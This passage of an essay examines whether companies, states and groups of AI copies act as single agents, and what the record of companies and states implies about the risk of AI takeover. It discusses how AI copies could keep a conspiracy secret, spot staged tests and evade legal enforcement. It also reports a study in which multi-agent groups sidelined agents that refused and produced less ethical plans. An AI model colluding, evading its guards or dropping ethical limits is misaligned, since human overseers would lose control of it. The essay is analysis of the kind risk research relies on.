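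A board can hope that its members disagree in less varied ways. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the paradox disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle. Our directors cannot line up this way. The votes on P and Q put Ann in the middle, but on "P and Q" she is the only yes, standing between two noes. Directors who range from optimists to pessimists are more likely to meet the condition.

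Finally, the group can treat some claims as more basic than others. If the directors vote only on P and Q and derive the decision from those votes, the company launches the product even though two of the three directors think it should not. If they vote only on whether to launch, the company does not launch, but it has no agreed reason for its decision.

Voting on the premises can lead to stranger results. If there is a third requirement, that the product is legal, and each of the three directors doubts a different requirement, then each requirement passes by two votes to one. The company launches a product that every director thinks it should not launch. This is the best evidence that a company's judgements can be more than the sum of its members' judgements, but the company is still not independent of them, since its judgement follows from their votes. A real board might also notice the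 result and reconsider. In the original example, Ben could prevent the launch by pretending to doubt that customers want the product.

### When a majority's preferences go in a circle

A similar problem arises with goals. Suppose the directors rank three uses for the company's money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Expansion | Dividends | Wages |
| Ben | Dividends | Wages | Expansion |
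| Carla | Wages | Expansion | Dividends |

On a board of three directors, two may prefer expansion to dividends, two dividends to wages, and two wages to expansion. Whatever the board chooses, two directors would rather have something else. The result depends on the order of voting, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the company's goal. If the board first chooses between expansion and dividends and then puts the winner against wages, wages win. If it starts with dividends and wages, expansion wins.

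The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem when there are three or more options. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking if it must also respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how members rank those two, and avoid making one member a dictator. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare Arrow's theorem with their own and conclude that the two are related, but neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

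Both theorems show that a group cannot always get stable goals just by counting votes on each question, but they do not show that a group cannot have goals. Companies have other means, such as a chief executive who sets priorities or a plan that binds later decisions. These make a company more consistent, but they also allow its decisions to differ from what most of its members want.

### Is profit the goal or a summary?

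Economists usually model a firm as maximising profit. List suggests that such a firm may fit their picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. But "the company wants profit" could also be a summary of where different people's wishes overlap. A manager may want a bonus, a shareholder a dividend, and an engineer the budget for an interesting project, and all three may support decisions that raise profits. We can tell the two apart by looking at cases where these wishes conflict. A company with profit as its own goal would keep pursuing it even when the people in charge preferred something else.

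Kuipers thinks that large companies have something like goals of their own. A tiny corporation is hardly distinct from its founders, but the head of a large one keeps the job only as long as others see their actions as serving the company's goals. The law can also hold a company to a goal. Kuipers cites a 2010 Delaware court ruling that the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had failed in their duty to eBay, a shareholder, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. The founders evidently wanted something other than the highest return, so the company's legal goal differed from theirs. One could still object that the court simply sided with one set of owners against another.

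Kuipers also argues that competition gives companies a drive to survive, because those that fail to accumulate wealth disappear. But competition can make companies look as if they pursue profit when none of them does. Suppose a thousand restaurants choose their menus at random, and nine hundred lose money and close. The remaining hundred menus will look designed for profit. If customers' tastes then change, a restaurant that pursues profit will change its menu, while one that was merely lucky will keep it and may close.

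Yudkowsky, in the Arbital article, stresses that companies pursue their supposed goals only loosely. Some act as if they want to survive, and others as if their executives are too lazy to respond to competition. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of personal legal liability. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would bear the greatest legal risk, but much of the benefit would go to others. Even a tobacco company consists of people who might refuse to be turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky admits that a board could manoeuvre itself into a decision that would destroy its own members, but he thinks companies rarely act as a unit against the personal interests of everyone in them.

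Kuipers and Yudkowsky can both be right. In List's account, a group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. An agent can also limit how far it pursues its goals, as most people do. Yudkowsky's examples show that a company is a poor model of a machine that pursues one goal without limit, but not that companies have no goals. The goal of making a profit probably explains a firm's prices and investments fairly well, but it should explain much less about decisions that threaten the freedom or income of the people making them, or go against their conscience.

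### States, markets and humanity

States are also good candidates for group agents. Researchers often modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. This model may work for a decision about missiles that a few leaders make together, but much less well for farm policy, where ministries and regions have conflicting aims. A state's goals can also change within weeks of an election, even though its citizens are almost all the same.

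A market is a much weaker candidate for having goals of its own. The price of bread summarises a lot of information, so we could perhaps call it a belief, but nothing in the market represents how much bread there should be. The market also has no staff to carry out a decision. Traders can set a price without agreeing on anything except their own trades.

Humanity has no procedure for choosing goals, and nobody has the authority to act for it. Nearly everyone might prefer less pollution, and countries could still keep polluting because each leaves it to the others to cut back. Calling humanity a superintelligence therefore describes what people can achieve together, and doesn't imply that humanity has a goal that could conflict with the goals of the people in it.

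### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a more precise test. They treat a group as one agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. To apply the test, a researcher builds a detailed model in which every member is a separate agent, and a simple model in which the group is a single agent with one goal. A translation connects the two models. The researcher then changes something, such as what the members want, and checks whether both models give the same answer. In symbols, the simple model is valid if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

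P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*))

Here *V* stands for what happens in the detailed model and *V*\* for what happens in the simple one. The function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and ω does the same for changes.

The test uses changes in circumstances because any fixed pattern of behaviour fits some goal. We could even call a rock an agent that is indifferent to everything, but that description fits whatever the rock does, so it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour depends on its circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be such an agent if its members act the same way whatever changes around them. The lucky restaurants with fixed menus would fail the test for the same reason.

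A simulation tests the idea with five countries and 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total. The simulation then reduces the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A model that treats each country as a single agent predicts how much each will pollute after the change. The table compares the model's error with that of a baseline that assumes nothing changes.

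| How each country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| It chooses the best total for its citizens, with payments that reward honest reports | 95.0% lower |
| It adopts the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

A country can behave much like a single agent even though its citizens disagree. When a random citizen makes each decision, the country is hard to predict as an agent, even though every decision comes from a perfectly rational person. This difficulty is partly due to chance, since no model could predict which citizen would be chosen.

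The first result was almost guaranteed, because with honest reports each country maximises the sum of its citizens' benefits, which has the same mathematical form as a country's goal in the simple model. The median vote was also an easy case. Given what the other countries do, each citizen has one preferred level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Majority preferences therefore cannot form a cycle, so the simulation leaves out the situation in which Arrow's theorem would be a problem. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and do not claim that it is realistic.

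### One machine or many copies

A single AI system can also be a group of parts. In actor-critic learning, a common machine learning method, an actor chooses what to do and a critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a version with a single decision, the two together still behave like one agent that maximises the reward. So a machine can have a goal that none of its parts has, and the same might be true of a company. But engineers designed the actor and the critic to fit together, whereas managers and shareholders have aims of their own.

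Yudkowsky expects that a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. A good argument for this is that the copies all want the same outcome, because the number of paperclips in the world is the same for every copy. None of them has a family to support or fears going to prison for the others' benefit. A company of such copies would not need to pay them bonuses to make them care about its goal.

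The argument fails if the goal refers to the copy that has it. Suppose two identical copies each have the goal "I should keep running", and there is only enough hardware for one. Each copy's goal is met only if that copy runs, so the goals conflict even though they are worded identically. The same is true if each copy's goal is for its own answer to receive the highest score. Training that rewards each copy for its own results might produce goals of this kind, though a copy might also come to count the success of the others as its own. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing a goal without the word "I", but they do not write the goals that a system picks up in training.

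Copies with the same goal can also disagree about how to achieve it if they have different information. If Ann, Ben and Carla were three copies of one program that had read different reports about the product, they could cast the votes in the first table, and reach the same contradiction, without any conflict of interest. If they exchange their evidence instead of their votes, and all reason from it in the same way, they should reach the same conclusion, which people often fail to do even after reading the same reports. Until they have done so, however, the copies may want to do different things.

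Agents that share a goal and have full information may still fail the test for being one agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents who know the payoffs each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 2 if they both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If they start with 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can remain stuck there. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick 1 twice, so the pair fails the test. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes.

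Exact copies have another reason to choose 1, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. But thinking alike is a problem when they need to act differently. If there are two jobs and each copy should take one, identical copies will choose the same job until something distinguishes them. Giving each copy a different number would easily solve this.

How unified a group of copies would be therefore depends mostly on what each copy wants. Copies that care only about a result in the world, and can exchange evidence quickly, should have far fewer internal conflicts than any company. Copies that each want to survive could be less united than a company's employees, who at least have contracts, wages and a common employer. To find out which kind a group is, researchers could adapt the prediction test by telling the copies that their task will go better if they shut one of them down, then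 seeing whether that copy helps with the shutdown.

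## What the record of companies and states says about the danger from AI

Large companies have existed for about four centuries without destroying humanity. Grace uses this fact to test the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably cause a catastrophe. When she replaces "AI" with "corporation", the same reasoning implies that companies would probably cause a catastrophe, which few people expect. The original argument must therefore leave out something that separates AI from companies.

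### The standard case with one word changed

In Grace's summary, the standard case has three premises:

1. Any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it from humans.

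"Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Many companies pass that test in their own line of work.

Grace gives three reasons for the first premise. Goal-directed systems are economically useful, training may produce goals that nobody intended, and a system with inconsistent goals has reason to make them more consistent. The first and third reasons also apply to companies, since investors want a company that pursues a goal, and a company that works against itself loses money. The second does not, because nobody makes a company by machine learning, but Grace does not think the argument depends on it.

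The second premise rests on how hard it is to choose goals and pass them on. It is hard to find a useful goal that stays harmless when a powerful system pursues it, and easy to find one that is useful for a while and disastrous later. Her example of the second kind, in the version about AI, is "maximize company revenue", which could equally be a company's goal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a similar comparison by Roberto Tallarita, who writes about corporate governance. Investors can write some rules for a company but, like AI programmers, cannot write one for every situation.

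For the third premise, a superhuman system could take over quickly, through new technology or by improving itself. It could also gather money and influence, as companies do, and take over slowly by doing so faster than people can.

One could answer that the people in companies hold them back, or that companies are not clever or consistent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such reasons may be correct. But the original argument includes none of them, so anyone who relies on one has to add it as a premise and show that AI is different. Her objection therefore does not show that AI is safe. She concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how one could show that it is overwhelmingly likely.

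Four centuries without a catastrophe make a high annual risk from companies unlikely, but they don't rule out a lower risk that is still serious. If companies had a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, humanity would have had only about a 2% chance of surviving this long, so the risk was probably lower. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival would have been 67%, and we could not tell such a world from a safe one. Over a thousand years, that same annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of civilisation ending. Early companies were also much weaker than today's, so the relevant record is shorter than four centuries.

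### What might separate companies from AI

Some of Grace's critics restate the case for danger from AI so that it no longer applies to companies. They argue that, whether or not the first superhuman system can take over, people will keep building more capable ones because they want things that are very hard to get, such as an end to all disease, or victory in an election against an opponent who also uses AI. Eventually some system will be able to overpower humanity. A company cannot grow in this way, because it employs only a small part of humanity. Even Walmart, with about 2.1 million staff, employs roughly one person in 4,000.

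However, headcount is a poor measure of power. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers. The stronger point in this reply is that a company's ability is limited by the people it can hire and coordinate, while an AI system's may not be. This supplies the missing premise, but the ability needed to take over the world is not fixed, because people will learn to control AI systems and may use some of them to guard against others. The critics expect AI to improve faster than people learn. If they are right, the danger depends largely on whether people can trust the AI guards.

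The same critics say that companies are only partly united, since their employees want different things and are hard to coordinate. This probably explains much of companies' restraint, but AI systems might have the same problem. A commenter compared a seizure of power by many AI systems to a military coup. Soldiers could overthrow most governments if they acted together, but many coups fail because plotters cannot trust each other, since someone willing to break a promise to the government may also break one to the other plotters.

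Copies of one AI system may find it easier than people do to keep a plot secret. Suppose a plot fails if any member reports it, and each member has a 5% chance of doing so. Twenty people who decide independently will keep the secret 36% of the time, and two hundred almost never will. Two hundred copies that always decide alike will keep it 95% of the time. Their similarity would help them conspire, though it also makes them poor at correcting each other's mistakes. It would also help their guards, who could invite one copy into a staged plot and learn from its response what the others would do, unless the copy recognised the test.

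The critics replied to the commenter that AI systems might be dangerous without conspiring. One system could become far more capable than the rest before society adapts. Or the systems could all obey the law while people, who still legally own everything, find it harder and harder to get what they want. In the second case, the AI systems' failure to coordinate would not protect people.

Another critic rejected the comparison outright, arguing that people do not combine into superintelligent companies, and that if they did, those companies would need to be given the right values. This argument is consistent, and it is true if a superintelligence is measured against large groups of experts. But it also means that companies' behaviour, good or bad, is no evidence about superintelligence, so someone who accepts the argument cannot cite companies' crimes as a warning about AI.

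Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that every company faces rivals of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, public opinion and suppliers it cannot do without. The people in all of these groups think as fast as the company's managers and at least as well. A court can also punish the managers personally, however much the company stands to gain. A machine that could design its own organisms or factories might not need suppliers, and would then have no reason to maintain a good reputation with them.

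These differences depend on circumstances, so they may not apply to every superintelligence. If many AI systems of similar strength appeared around the same time, each would have rivals. But rivalry between companies protects people partly because the companies need human workers and customers. AI systems could limit each other's power and still agree that human wishes don't matter much, just as two states can keep a stable peace by dividing a third between them.

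Arbital also objects to how both sides use the comparison. In its view, arguing that superintelligences are no more dangerous than companies treats them as harmless because they have a precedent. It also holds that calling companies the real danger changes the subject, unless one has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. The first criticism works only if the differences on Arbital's list are real and large, which is what Grace asks her opponents to show.

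### Tobacco, private armies and nuclear weapons

Grace describes the harms from companies as problems that people and their organisations can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Whether the harm from smoking counts as under control depends on that definition. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to the World Health Organization. By 1950, researchers had published strong evidence that it causes lung cancer, but tobacco companies disputed the evidence for decades while they went on selling cigarettes.

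Arbital counts tobacco companies among those that have behaved psychopathically. Their employees might have refused to be turned into paperclips, but that did little to protect smokers, because no employee had to kill anyone directly. The deaths came decades later, among strangers, and nobody could trace any one of them to a particular meeting or advertisement. Many employees smoked too. People can be expected to stop their organisation from doing something that would obviously kill them, but they are much less likely to stop it from doing slow damage that they can doubt.

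The East India Company is evidence that companies are not harmless by nature. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants. It was free to raise an army, and two centuries later it had about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India, which it had used its army to take over. When famine struck Bengal in 1770, millions died while the company continued to collect taxes. The British state eventually restrained the company, and in 1858 took its territories away. Modern companies may be peaceful mainly because states do not let them have armies.

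States seem to be a better comparison than companies for judging the danger from AI. If we expect the most capable AI systems to be the most dangerous, we should look for precedents among the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Someone advising a world that had never had an organisation larger than a family would have to describe governments as well as companies.

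States have a much worse record than companies. Governments have murdered millions of their own citizens, and several have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them by accident. The lack of a nuclear war so far is weak evidence of safety. If the risk had been 1% a year since 1949, when a second country tested a bomb, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still be 46%.

A government is supposed to protect its citizens, while a company answers to its owners. This difference makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because some of the worst disasters came from organisations whose official purpose was the welfare of the people they harmed. On the other hand, no government has ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. Rulers die, rivals resist, and soldiers and officials sometimes stop obeying.

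The history of states therefore fits Grace's rewritten argument better than the history of companies does. Powerful organisations with bad goals have caused enormous harm, which extended roughly as far as their power did. But they could not reach everyone, or keep their power without the help of people who could turn against them.

### Ted Chiang's mirror

Some people think the comparison explains why anyone fears AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to turn the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue growth just as single-mindedly and try to destroy every competitor. He thinks businesspeople imagine superintelligence as a ruthless monopolist because they behave that way themselves, when it could just as well be a kind genie or a mathematician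 who proves theorems too abstract for people to understand.

Chiang considers technology executives' fear of AI sincere but mistaken. He does not accuse them of inventing the danger to distract attention from their businesses. If they had, he says, Mark Zuckerberg would have given the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was rather complacent about AI.

Chiang also argues that the strawberry-picking AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Almost every adult has done this, so he finds it odd that a machine smarter than any human could not. He notes that companies lack insight too. Their managers are capable of it, but the market does not reward them for using it.

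That last remark undermines the argument. If intelligent managers can see the harm their company does and carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping, a machine could do the same. It would understand that people do not want strawberry fields everywhere, but it would keep the same goal. Scott Alexander makes this point about companies in his reply on Slate Star Codex, where he says that people at Facebook know users value time with their friends, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He agrees with Chiang that companies and superintelligent machines would both pursue a goal without caring about everything humans value.

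Alexander's main complaint is that Chiang treats a resemblance between the fear of AI and the people who hold it as evidence that the danger is imaginary. Anyone can explain away a belief like this. As a parody, Alexander suggests that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the money that should go to the humanities. He also disputes the history, saying that the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. Film stars often warn about global warming, and the terrible behavior of some of them isn't evidence that the climate is fine.

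Several readers replied that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang's essay was about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. They are partly right, since Chiang mostly wants companies to behave better and governments to regulate them, and this advice would be just as good if superintelligence were a serious threat. But he also says that fears of superintelligence do not reflect a real threat, and Alexander's reply succeeds against that claim, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true.

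Companies build the most capable AI systems, yet the dispute also treats companies and AI as rival dangers. One of Grace's readers argued that the gap between companies' interests and humanity's is a major source of AI risk. If competition pushes a company to release a system before it is safe, both the company and the system contribute to any resulting harm.

### Which restraints would carry over

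Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to give AI good goals when they never managed to do so with companies. He has a point, but people mostly control companies without giving them good goals. They make bad behaviour expensive, buy from someone else, or refuse to take part.

**Law and liability.** A fine works if the offender owns something and thinks it may be caught, so fines deter less as offenders get better at hiding. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking a rule and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine of more than $50 million should deter it. If it were clever enough to cut that chance to 1%, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, which may be more than it owns. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues more generally that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can enforce them, while a superintelligence might predict and defeat enforcement or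 manipulate the people in charge.

Less capable systems are easier to control through the law, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a way to do it. AI agents would hold property through a legal entity called an "A-corp", whose assets authorities could monitor. A court could then confiscate a misaligned agent's assets or dissolve its A-corp. Holding property this way might help an agent gather resources while it behaves well and turn on people later. The paper answers that such an agent would want resources anyway and, without an A-corp, would get them in less visible ways. But an agent with bad intentions could keep a respectable A-corp and hide other assets elsewhere, as people do with companies. The proposal would work best on agents that gain more from legal business than from crime.

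For now, the law can also punish the people who build and run an AI system. This restraint carries over to AI most easily because it does not depend on the system's goals. It fails if nobody can foresee or stop what the system does, or if the system no longer needs an owner.

Competition can restrain AI providers because customers can leave one that treats them badly, as they can leave a bank. But customers can respond only to bad treatment they notice, and competition also rewards companies that remove safeguards their customers do not care about. Competition did little to restrain tobacco companies, since their customers were addicted and every brand was harmful.

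Companies act slowly, which gives governments time to respond, though governments still took decades to restrict smoking. An AI system that thinks much faster than people do could go through many plans before a committee holds its first meeting. It would still have to wait for factories and deliveries, so people would have more time to stop a plan that needs new buildings than one that needs only computers.

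**Refusal and leaks.** A paralegal who was supposed to sort internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson secretly copied thousands of pages as a matter of conscience, and they became public in 1994. They showed that the company had privately considered nicotine addictive for some thirty years, which competitors and regulators had failed to expose.

AI agents can refuse too, and developers train them to. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this restrains a group. They set up a consultancy of AI agents that had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other. They gave it ten business problems, each based on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wants more market share and profit. The real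 lender, Countrywide Financial, had pursued these through discriminatory loans. The researchers also gave two tasks to a team of programming agents. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more readers.

The groups of agents did better than single agents on the business goals, but worse on an ethics score based on the developer's published rules for its models. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that cooperated, so the final proposal was unlikely to contain a refusal.

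Refusals explain only part of the difference. With Anthropic's model Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues left out refusals. On a request to help a social media company grow, for instance, single agents scored 6.53 and groups 3.41. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the division of labour, because an agent with a narrow task, such as cutting costs, overlooks ethical limits on the project as a whole. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

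An AI model scored the consultancy's proposals, so the exact numbers may be somewhat inaccurate. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from found the same gap, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (a correlation of 0.57). The experiment also had no human consultancy for comparison. Employees of the real companies evidently went along with much the same conduct, so human groups may become less ethical in a similar way.

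A human employee whose colleagues ignore a refusal can go to a journalist or a regulator, but the agents could email only the contacts on their list, so one that refused had nobody else to tell. Developers could give agents a way to alert outsiders, although an agent that misunderstands its instructions would then raise false alarms. Inspectors could also read the agents' messages, since a group of AI agents can leave a complete record, which a meeting of managers usually does not. Unlike an employee who leaks, though, the inspectors would be outsiders and would have to know what to look for.

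### Companies that no longer need people

A company that employs people must pay them, avoid driving them away, and give them information they could leak. If it replaces them with AI, it is free of these restraints even if its goals stay the same. For example, if each of a thousand employees independently has a 1% chance of exposing a serious crime by the company, exposure is almost certain. If only twenty employees remain, the chance falls to 18%, and the owners can lower it further by choosing those twenty for their loyalty.

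*Position*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that something similar could happen to a whole civilisation. It claims that economies, states and cultures have mostly served human interests because they could not thrive without human participation. Companies needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had to offer people something in return. If machines become better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, that reason disappears. This could happen without any machine seizing power, since each company that replaces staff and each ministry that hands decisions to a computer may only be keeping up with its competitors.

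The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and people with less political power would find it harder to protect their share of the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. They think it could cause humans to lose their influence permanently, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

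We can take less comfort from Grace's comparison because all the companies in her record needed people. That need may be the main reason the record is so mild, so we can learn little from it about a company with no employees. Such a company might still need customers, but those customers would not have to be ordinary people. If wages disappear, most of the money will belong to those who own machines, and companies will make what those owners or other companies want.

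AI would probably replace human workers only partially at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If these teams are more efficient, they could win the market even if the assistants lead them to produce work that no longer reflects human values. A person would then be present at every step but have little influence on the result.

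In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between the economy, politics and culture, but in their account it always makes things worse. Jedlička finds it implausible that people would gradually lose power without organising against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. He also expects people to react to what they believe is coming, much as customers can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Conflict could therefore begin well before machines can replace most workers.

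The history of companies supports Jedlička on this point. Workers formed unions, went on strike and won laws on safety and working hours, often against fierce opposition. But strikes worked because companies lost money when their workers stayed at home. Resistance to AI will have the same force only while companies still need most of their workers, so its timing matters. People may find it hard to agree on when to act, because each replacement of workers by AI looks small and many make products cheaper.

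Oil states are a rough precedent for governments that need their people less. A ruler who can pay for an army by selling oil has less need to tax people, and less reason to ask for their consent. Many oil-rich countries are dictatorships. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It put much of the money into a public fund that parliament oversees. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them, and the example cannot show whether a democracy would survive if its government stopped needing its people.
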